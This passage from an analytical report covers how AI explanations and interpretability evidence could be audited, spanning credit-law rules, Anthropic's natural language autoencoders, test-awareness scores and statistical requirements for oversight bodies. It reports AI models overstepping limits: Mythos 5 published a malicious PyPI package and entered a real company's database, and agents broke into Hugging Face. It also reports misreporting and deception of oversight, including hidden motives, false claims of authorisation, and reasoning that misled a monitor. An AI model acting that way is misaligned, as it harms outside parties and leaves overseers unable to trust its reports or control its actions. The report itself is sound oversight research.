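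None of these provisions, as adopted in 2024, sets an error rate for explanations or requires that a second analyst be able to reproduce them. The Act does require companies to declare how accurate the system itself is. A bank would therefore have to report the accuracy of its lending model, but not how often its charts show a small attribution for postcode when the model depends on postcode.

Regulators have not yet had to decide what makes this documentation adequate. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, delays important obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The high-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws apply from 2 August 2028.

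US law is more specific about credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out a main reason. A lender that hid the role of gender by citing only income would break this rule, but someone would have to discover the omission before the rule could be enforced.

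The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a credit score. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These two background populations can give different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 15 for time in their current job. If people who only just passed average 30 and 28, the applicant's larger shortfall is on time in the job (13 points against 10). If all applicants average 33 and 25, the larger shortfall is on income (13 against 10).

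Other methods are acceptable if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either approved method. This requirement is close to a stability test, but the commentary gives no number for how similar the results must be, and the two approved methods can give conflicting results.

US bank regulators also supervise how banks check their models. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, told banks to have each model challenged by people independent of its developers, and set no numerical limit on error. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced it on 17 April 2026 and mainly concerns organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the other two regulators, presents the new guidance as a set of principles and a risk-based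 approach. Such an approach generally leaves each bank to judge how much error it can accept.

According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), so it doesn't cover the most capable language models. Much of the public evidence about how those models work internally comes from their developers.

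### Turning a model's activity into text

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, publishes a system card for each major release, describing the model's abilities and how it behaved in safety tests. Some of this evidence now comes from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which produce internal readouts in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic trains one:

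1. Run the model on a text and record its internal activity at one word and one layer, as a long list of numbers.
2. Give that list to a second copy of the model, the verbalizer, which writes a few short paragraphs describing it.
3. Give only the description to a third copy, the reconstructor, which tries to reproduce the original numbers.
4. Adjust both copies so that the reconstruction gets closer to the original, and repeat with many other texts.

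If $h$ is the original activity, $\bar h$ the average activity, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the reconstruction is typically still about 55% as far from the true activity as the average is ($\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$).

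Training rewards any description that allows a good reconstruction, whether or not it is true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which they ask to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in the text. This keeps the descriptions readable, but the researchers acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases. An NLA may describe thoughts partly because the summaries it was first trained on described them.

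To check whether the two copies had developed a private code, the researchers also tried paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Individual statements could still be false.

### What the readouts added to an audit

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They were most helpful when they suggested something that researchers could check in another way. For example, early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers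 suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of sparse autoencoder features supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the word where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The same descriptions could have supported a more alarming conclusion if they had been quoted without their position.

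Researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In a second test, a prompt told the model that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a random change to the activity did. These edits give better evidence than a plausible description because they show that the edited content affected what the model did. But the model's original behaviour in the second test depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model, so outsiders would have trouble checking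 the result.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how much NLAs help an auditor. Researchers trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, to behave in ways it believed scoring software would favour, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that motive. An AI auditor with NLAs but no access to the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

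That is a large improvement, but the sensitivity is still low. At 13% per attempt, an overseer would need about 22 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and repeated attempts on one model may well fail for the same reason. The test also didn't include a model without a hidden motive, so it doesn't show how often such an auditor would report one that wasn't there.

The result depended on which layer the NLA read. Descriptions from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the hidden motive. Those from an NLA for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned some of the odd habits, but not the motive behind them. The NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated on Opus 4.6 also read a layer two thirds of the way through. If an NLA finds no sign of a hidden motive, an overseer would need to know whether anyone had tried other layers.

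NLA descriptions also contain fabricated details. One description of the couplet about the rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Such errors did not become rarer as reconstruction improved, so a high FVE does not ensure that a description is accurate. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true. But recurrence is weaker evidence than independent confirmation, because the same NLA is processing closely related activity and could repeat the same mistake.

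All these error checks concern statements about the text, which people can compare with the text itself, but nobody has an equivalent record of a model's thoughts. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, argues that even repeated themes need independent validation before anyone treats them as audit findings. Dubach also worries that developers might reward models for activity that looks harmless when decoded, which would teach the models to satisfy the reader.

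An NLA is also impractical to apply to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. An auditor therefore has to choose which passages to examine, and a developer that wanted a reassuring result could pick the passages most likely to produce one.

### Scores for suspecting a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, gave this as its main concern when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they might also suspect one without writing that they do.

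Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description of the activity at each one. Another language model then judged whether each description referred to being tested. If any of the 50 did, they counted the transcript as "aware". Two of the researchers checked 186 of these judgments and agreed with 97%.

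On a test of whether the model would do destructive things while writing code, 16% of transcripts counted as showing awareness of being tested, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations on Anthropic's website.

Of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's programming assistant, 2 counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests. The researchers treated this 4% as an approximate false alarm rate and noted that 10 of 16 evaluations scored above 5%. But with only 50 transcripts, a 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation that scored 6% might therefore not differ from ordinary use, while a score of 26% is clearly higher.

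The rule that one description in 50 is enough also makes the percentages hard to interpret. If false alarms were independent, a false-alarm rate of 4% with 50 tokens would rise to about 34% with 500 ($1 - 0.96^{10}$), with no change in the model. Sampling can also miss suspicion. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it wrote about being tested more often than the NLA score indicated, because 50 random tokens from a long response rarely included the passage about testing.

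The best evidence that the score measures something real comes from experiments that should have changed the model's suspicion of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts for 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests, and the score fell or stayed the same in all of them, though some of the changes were small enough to be noise. Pushing the model's activity towards or away from a pattern associated with testing also moved the score in the expected direction. They conclude that the score is useful for comparing conditions but isn't calibrated, so a score of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

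Comparing models requires more caution than comparing prompts, because each model has its own NLA and some NLAs reconstruct activity better than others. A new model could score higher because it is more suspicious, or because its NLA is better at putting suspicion into words.

Anthropic has also reported internal evidence of suspicion for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, summarises the figures from its system card. The analysis found internal signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The breakdown by turn, meaning one response within a conversation, was:

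| Evidence of suspicion | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written by the model only | 0.8% |
| Both internal and written | 0.3% |

The model wrote about its suspicion in 1.1% of turns, and the internal analysis clearly detected suspicion in only about a quarter of those (0.3% of all turns). This roughly indicates the method's sensitivity, because a model that writes that it may be in a test has presumably represented that idea somewhere. The true sensitivity could be higher if some of the unclear turns also contained written suspicion. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that 29% is an upper limit. Anthropic considered the rate low enough, together with other evidence, for a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual cases.

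Outsiders can do little to check such figures. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some of the card's headline results depend on internal test frameworks, proprietary methods or configurations that the public can't use. It adds that this is common in the industry, and that Anthropic gives more information on some points than OpenAI and Google do.

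### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic also publishes broader risk reports, which combine evidence about its models and safeguards. The August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low". In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after several incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The change resembles widening a confidence interval without moving the estimate, but a verbal rating gives readers no interval to check.

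The report describes a safeguard in which a language model reads transcripts of other models' work, including their written reasoning, and flags signs of sabotage. The monitor uses this reasoning as evidence of what the models are doing, so its accuracy depends partly on whether the reasoning is honest.

Anthropic also had a Claude model, Mythos 5, check a draft of the report for anything misrepresented, left out or redacted too heavily. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code. Its review took 24 minutes and began with a note about the model's own conflict of interest. A review like this can be useful when it identifies an omission that people can confirm. The model's approval would be weaker evidence, because it is another written account by one of the systems the report assesses.

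Readers of the report also depend on what Anthropic chose to include. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi found the report moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

### A monitor that believed the model

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Each model was doing a hacking exercise in which it had to find a hidden piece of text. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

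Anthropic was most concerned about the incident involving Mythos 5. The model decided to break into its fictional target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. Throughout the incident, the model wrote that it was inside a simulation.

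On 30 July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. It withdrew that interpretation in September, acknowledging it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements in drawing firm conclusions about their beliefs.

The same reasoning would also have misled the monitor from the Risk Report. Anthropic ran the monitor on the three incidents it had studied most closely:

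| Model | Monitor's result with the model's reasoning | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Not reported |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident after the model wrote about the harm | No flags on the actions alone |

In the first case, the monitor accepted the claim that the environment was simulated and concluded that the attack was harmless. Removing the reasoning made the monitor much better, but in the third case it would have removed the only material that raised an alarm. An overseer can't assume that a monitor works better with the reasoning or without it. These figures come only from transcripts of attacks, so they don't show how many harmless actions the monitor would flag without seeing the model's reasons for them.

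In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office pressed for evidence other than transcripts. The letter points out that Mythos 5 correctly recognised that publishing the package would be a real attack if the environment were real, then argued itself out of that concern. A transcript alone can't rule out that a model has reasoned its way out of a correct conclusion.

### Checking the model's account

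Anthropic tried several ways of checking whether Mythos 5's stated belief was justified. In one, it showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real for only 1% of its actions. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the copies had to answer the question and the original could leave it unaddressed. But the original did so for only 27% of actions and described the evidence as simulated for 72%, so this difference doesn't explain most of the gap.

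The researchers then edited the transcript at a point shortly before the model committed to publishing the package. They added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine security certificates, and let the model continue. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11% without the added signs. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, so its written doubts were a poor guide to what it would do. Only an explicit statement that the connection led to the public internet, and not to a replica, stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route.

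Its answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When they interrupted the model and asked whether it might be causing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. When they told it that its answer was a private note its operators would not read, it did so 27% of the time. Opus 4.7 also changed its answers about the real company it had attacked. When asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it said yes in 75% of samples. When then asked who had granted that authorisation and whether it covered a real company, it conceded every time that it was not authorised. A reviewer who asked only the first question would usually reach the opposite conclusion from one who asked both.

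Internal readouts gave weaker evidence. Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions contained a sign that the environment was real, but the surrounding text did not. Anthropic did not report how often an NLA produces this sign when a model really is in a simulation. Without that baseline, readers cannot tell how much of the 19% reflects hidden knowledge and how much is NLA error.

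A second readout, called the template lens, compares a model's activity with the activity that usually comes before a given word. Words such as "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The control makes this result easier to interpret, but the difference is small, and positions from the same transcript are not independent.

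Anthropic also looked for signs that models were making excuses. The internal research model, which had broken into an outside company's system, gave 300 answers when asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of them, but then continued with its task in 210 of those. Using the NLA, Anthropic found stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. It found no reliable sign in comparison answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If the comparison included only the other 15 "no" answers, this result would mean little, because a sample of 15 would contain no signs about half the time even if they were as common as in the 210.

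Anthropic raises a more innocent interpretation when discussing similar readouts from Mythos 5. A model that writes an argument for carrying on is literally "building a justification for continuing", so an NLA readout to that effect may only be describing the text. Anthropic calls the internal evidence for Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own. It says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. In this case the replays seem more persuasive, since they measured what the model did when the evidence changed and didn't depend on its honesty.

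In a separate case in August 2026, METR interpreted the behaviour of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how an evaluation was scored. Server records and tool calls can show which systems an agent entered, but a conclusion about motive is harder to support because any reasoning the agents wrote could be incomplete or biased in the same way as Mythos 5's.

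Anthropic built a simplified version of that attack to test one possible cause. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 it had trained to exploit scoring flaws did in 38% of runs. This result supports the idea that such training makes the attack more likely, but it comes from one specially trained model and doesn't establish why OpenAI's agents acted as they did.

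### From one incident to a rate

The Mythos 5 incident shows that a model's reasoning can persuade a monitor to ignore a real attack, but not how often this happens. The transcript contains nearly 1,900 actions, but they all come from one run, and each depends on those before it. A confidence interval calculated as if they were independent would be far too narrow.

A single transcript can also make a rare outcome look typical. In one run, the internal research model stopped its attack after it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anyone who read only the original transcript might therefore overestimate how reliably the model stops once it realises its target is real.

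To estimate rates, Anthropic ran a simulated version of the exercise many times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, two newer models. The difference is far too large to be sampling noise. But the newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Models may also behave differently on the real internet than in a convincing simulation where an automated auditor tries to provoke them.

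Anthropic also searched for further incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth case. Its second search covered about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed. The second search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is encouraging, but a search that detected only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The review also relied on a Claude model to judge transcripts written by other Claude models, and Mythos 5's reasoning had already persuaded one such judge that an attack was harmless.

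## Statistical requirements an oversight body could set

Laws that require explanations set no standard for how reliable the explanations must be, so an oversight body would have to set its own. The evidence suggests six requirements. A developer would have to state its claim in advance, report an uncertainty interval, show that other reasonable analyses agree, outperform a null model, measure how often its method misses known faults, and give up control of anything it could manipulate. A filing can meet any one of these requirements and still be wrong, so they work best together.

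### State the claim and the estimand in advance

A short bar for postcode in a bank's chart could mean that changing an applicant's postcode barely changes the model's output, that postcode carries little information about the output, or that different neighbourhoods have similar approval rates. One of these can be true while the others are false, so the chart alone doesn't make a testable claim. An oversight body could require the bank to choose one claim before the analysis, write down the quantity it will estimate, and state what result would refute the claim.

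Suppose $f(x, p)$ is the approval probability the model gives an applicant with postcode $p$ and other details $x$. The bank could define its estimand as the average change when a random postcode $p'$ replaces the real one:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x, p') - f(x, p)\big|$$

The bank could then claim that $\theta$ is below 0.02, or two percentage points. This claim wouldn't cover discrimination through income or other features that differ between neighbourhoods, so the bank would need separate evidence about those.

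Researchers often word claims about model internals more strongly than their evidence allows. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares the wording of 186 such claims with the causal evidence behind them, and its averages imply that slightly more than half were overstated. A language model did the main annotation, and the paper warns against treating the figure as proof that the findings are untrustworthy.

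Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a "Validity Case", a document that ties the evidence to one claim and its permitted uses. It also sets out what happens if the evidence fails, such as withdrawing the claim or reconsidering past decisions. They describe an employer whose system predicts how long people will stay in a job, and who treats a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The prediction may be accurate, but people also leave because of bad conditions or better offers.

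Meeting this requirement takes little more than a dated document, but it could discourage unexpected discoveries, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting". An oversight body could accept such findings as leads and ask for confirmation on new data.

A more serious problem is that a developer can make a precise claim about the wrong quantity. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe a US health care algorithm that predicted patients' future costs instead of their medical needs. Less money had historically gone to Black patients with comparable illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected for extra support from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm could have passed an audit that checked only its cost predictions, so the oversight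 body needs a say in choosing the estimand.

### Report an interval and name what it covers

To show that $\theta$ is below 0.02, the bank needs the upper end of its interval to be below 0.02, not just the estimate. If it tests $n$ applicants and the changes have a standard deviation of $s$, the requirement is

$$\hat\theta + 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} < 0.02$$

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only the upper end of the confidence interval matters. If $s$ is 0.05 and the true average is 0.015, the bank needs about 620 applicants for an 80% chance of passing. If the true average is 0.019, it needs about 15,500. Developers whose models are close to the limit therefore need the most data, which seems reasonable.

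Small studies often can't support a claim of no difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) sets out an audit of claims that compressing a language model leaves its accuracy unchanged. The audit checks whether each original test was large enough to establish equality to within two percentage points, or within the claim's own margin. If it wasn't, the audit labels the claim "underpowered for its own assertion", though the claim may still be true. An oversight body could apply the same label to an explanation that claims no difference on the basis of too small a test.

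The bank would also have to state which variation its interval covers. *New Report*, a 2026 summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its publication AI 800-3, makes a comparable distinction between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and its accuracy on all similar questions. The second needs a wider interval, because a different selection of questions could have given a different score. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not across all similar questions.

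An interval can still create false confidence if it reflects only variation from the random seed, which caused almost none of the disagreement in *Explanation Multiplicity*. A list of everything the analyst held fixed would help.

### Show that other reasonable analyses agree

Mahale proposes a rule for this. The developer lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, cites a source for each, and runs the analysis under every combination. A published program turns each result into a statement. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications lead to statement $c$, the developer may file the most common statement only if

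$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of disagreement that the oversight body will tolerate. At $\alpha = 0.05$, 95% of specifications must agree, so two random specifications would lead to different statements at most about 10% of the time. For GPT-2 Small, 41.1% of specifications led to the most common statement. In the simplest version, with two possible statements, the share was 72.9%, still below the 80% required at the loosest tolerance Mahale considered.

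Under this rule, the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. Testing many specifications can also take less computation than running a separate search for each one. Mahale's 15,840 specifications required 1,320 circuit searches, because the software could apply several thresholds and scoring rules to each search. For a larger model, a developer could test a random sample of specifications. With a sample of 100, the developer could estimate a share of 90% to within about six percentage points.

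The developer writes the list of specifications and could use it to skew the result. If five specifications place a behaviour in the early layers and five place it in the late layers, adding 90 near-copies of one "early" specification raises the "early" share from 50% to 95%. A developer could also leave out failed runs. More than half of Mahale's specifications produced no statement, and if they had counted towards the total, the most common statement's share would have been 19.6%. An oversight body would need to approve the list and decide how to count failures.

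Developers can also get agreement by making uninformative claims. In Mahale's experiment, all circuits with at least 5,000 edges led to the same statement, so a developer who fixed the circuit size in that range could report 100% agreement. Random circuits that large also had 100% agreement with one another.

Méloux and colleagues suggest a different threshold for circuits. The analyst repeats the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and calls the circuit stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. The researchers call the threshold tentative, and their own bootstrap circuits had an average index of 0.561. A developer whose circuit missed the threshold would add a warning instead of withdrawing the circuit.

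The overlap rule can accept circuits that match only by chance and reject circuits that perform the same computation. Two random circuits that each contain 90% of a model's edges have an expected overlap of about 0.82, which is enough to pass. The circuits that Makou and colleagues found in their largest model seemed to perform the same computation, but they would fail because they overlapped by only 0.385. Mahale's rule is probably better for a regulator because it tests the statement the regulator will rely on. The overlap rule makes more sense when a developer plans to monitor or change particular edges.

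Neither rule would catch a bias that all the analyses share, a risk that Mukundan and colleagues point out.

### Beat a suitable null model

The oversight body could require the developer to run its whole analysis on null models that the body chooses, and to report a Monte Carlo p-value of at most 0.05 along with the size of the improvement. Null models with random weights need no training, so most of the extra work is repeating the analysis at least 20 times.

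Strict protection against false discoveries can make real ones harder to detect. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes JANUS, a method that looks for kinds of input on which a language model makes more errors. To measure false reports, the researchers shuffled the errors so that any pattern was accidental. On one benchmark, comparing possible patterns with 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced the chance of confirming a false pattern from 8.4% to 3.7%. But with samples as small as this benchmark's, JANUS rarely confirmed real differences of 5 to 15 percentage points between two groups' error rates. If this audit confirmed no weaknesses, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model had none.

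Null models are also less useful for checking reassuring explanations. Suppose a developer reports that a "deception" feature stayed inactive. It might stay inactive in a random network too, but that comparison wouldn't show whether the feature responds to deception. Finding out requires testing the method on a system that deceives.

### Measure sensitivity with seeded tests

In a seeded test, an examiner plants a known fault in some copies of a system and gives all the copies to analysts who don't know which are faulty. If the method misses a share $m$ of such faults, it has a $(1-m)^n$ chance of finding $n$ in a row. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the miss rate after a perfect record:

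$$m_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no misses in 59 trials, the examiner can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. Getting the bound down to 1% takes 299 trials. The numbers rise if the examiner allows some misses:

| Upper bound on miss rate | Trials with no misses | Trials with one miss | Trials with two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
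| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The examiner has to choose the numbers of trials and allowed misses in advance, or a developer could keep testing until the record looked good. Good methods can also fail, since one that misses only 1% of faults has a 45% chance of at least one miss in 59 trials.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to plan checks on whether an organisation still understands its research outputs. If a quarter of the outputs would fail, 17 random checks have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure.

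These calculations assume that the trials are independent. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, points out that repeated queries to one model are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than it looks. Faulty copies of one base model raise the same problem. If an examiner makes $k$ copies of each base model and results within each group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ trials are worth roughly

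$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If 60 trials use ten copies of each of six models, and results from copies of the same model have a correlation of 0.5, the trials provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. A perfect record would then give an upper bound of about 24% on the miss rate, compared with 5% if all 60 trials were independent.

The result also applies only to faults like the planted ones. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to detect lies by four language models. They measured accuracy as the probability that a probe scores a random lie above a random honest reply, where 0.5 is chance. The probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, in which a prompt told the model to deceive, and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, in which a model changed its usual answer under pressure,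 the probes for two of the models did no better than chance.

More training data usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie. A developer could therefore improve its score on familiar seeded tests while making its method less useful in practice.

An oversight body could keep some kinds of fault secret until the final test and require a separate sensitivity figure for each kind. At 59 trials per kind, ten kinds would take 590 trials. That is manageable for lending models that train in minutes, but could be extremely expensive for a large language model. The tests also cannot measure sensitivity to kinds of fault that nobody has thought of.

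### Guard against manipulation

A method may find most ordinary faults and still miss one that a developer has deliberately hidden. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that providers shouldn't define the benchmark, choose the evidence and decide what counts as success without outside scrutiny. For example, the bank could first submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its model, and the auditor could then choose the records, random seeds and some of the methods. This would stop the bank from submitting the best of 20 runs, or from changing the model unnoticed after learning how the auditor would test it.

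The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Goyal and colleagues found that the model's outputs were nearly enough to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. They also simulated a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Detectors that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however much data they had. Adding the model's raw scores and internal activity raised the average detection score from about 0.50 to 0.69. The simulated developer handed over real internal activity from the wrong input, and a developer who also faked the activity might be harder to catch.

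A developer could also show the auditor one model and deploy another. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), behavioural tests can't verify that a service is running the expected version of a model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit on secure hardware that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine. The auditor and developer load the model, data and audit code, and the hardware produces a signed record of what ran. They publish the result in a public registry, and users can check that they are using the audited model.

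Zero-knowledge proofs, an alternative that doesn't depend on trusted hardware, let a developer prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge auditing for on-demand audits, where its strong guarantees can justify the overhead. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers such proofs still too computationally demanding for language models with tens of billions of parameters, so secure hardware looks more practical for those.

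Neither technique shows that a model is honest. If a bank has trained its model to mislead SHAP, the auditor will get reliable proof that the misleading model is the one in use. The oversight body therefore needs a second analysis by people who are independent of the developer and haven't seen its results. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) says that outsiders don't regard companies' internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

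Outside investigators can face tight restrictions too. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Developers have real reasons to limit access, including trade secrets and users' privacy, but when they do, an oversight body should treat the findings as applying only to what the investigators could examine.

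### One filing worked through

Suppose a developer files an explanation that shows no sign of a particular hidden fault. In tests, the method that produced it found 16 of 20 planted faults and raised false alarms on 5% of sound systems. Assume that 10% of submitted systems have this fault.

Among 1,000 systems, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound. The method flags 80 of the faulty systems and 45 of the sound ones, which leaves 875 with a clean result. Of these, 20 are faulty, so a clean result lowers the risk from 10% to 2.3%. In general, if $b$ is the share of faulty systems, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false alarm rate,

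$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{b(1-s)}{b(1-s) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

Twenty trials are too few to measure sensitivity well. The 95% interval runs from about 56% to 94%, and a developer who knows the method could reduce the true sensitivity much further. In one case in the next table, manipulation lowers it to 20%.

| Sensitivity | Risk after a clean result | Risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
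| 80%, as measured | 2.3% | 64% |
| 56%, the lower end of the interval | 4.9% | 56% |
| 20%, after manipulation | 8.6% | 31% |

If there is manipulation, finding no fault is almost no evidence that none exists. The original 20 trials wouldn't reveal this unless the examiner had included faults designed to evade the method.

Mukundan and colleagues advise that when evidence supports only a range of values, a regulator should ask whether the proposed action is justified across the whole range. If a missed fault costs 20 times as much as a further investigation that would be certain to find it, investigating is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 5%. The oversight body could skip the investigation if the risk were 2.3%, or even 4.9%, which is just below the threshold, but not if it were 8.6%. It would therefore learn more from evidence about manipulation than from another 20 ordinary seeded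 tests.

The body might also want the risk after a clean result to be below 1%. That would require a sensitivity of at least 91.4%, and demonstrating it with 95% confidence would take 34 independent trials without a miss.

The remaining risk also depends on the starting figure of 10%. If 30% of systems were faulty, a system with a clean result from a method with 80% sensitivity would still have an 8.3% chance of being faulty. Past audits might provide a reasonable starting figure for discrimination in lending, but there is little basis for estimating how often language models have hidden motives. The developer could instead report that a clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by $(1-s)/(1-f)$, or about 0.21, and let the oversight body supply its own starting figure.

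### Whether reassuring explanations need stronger proof

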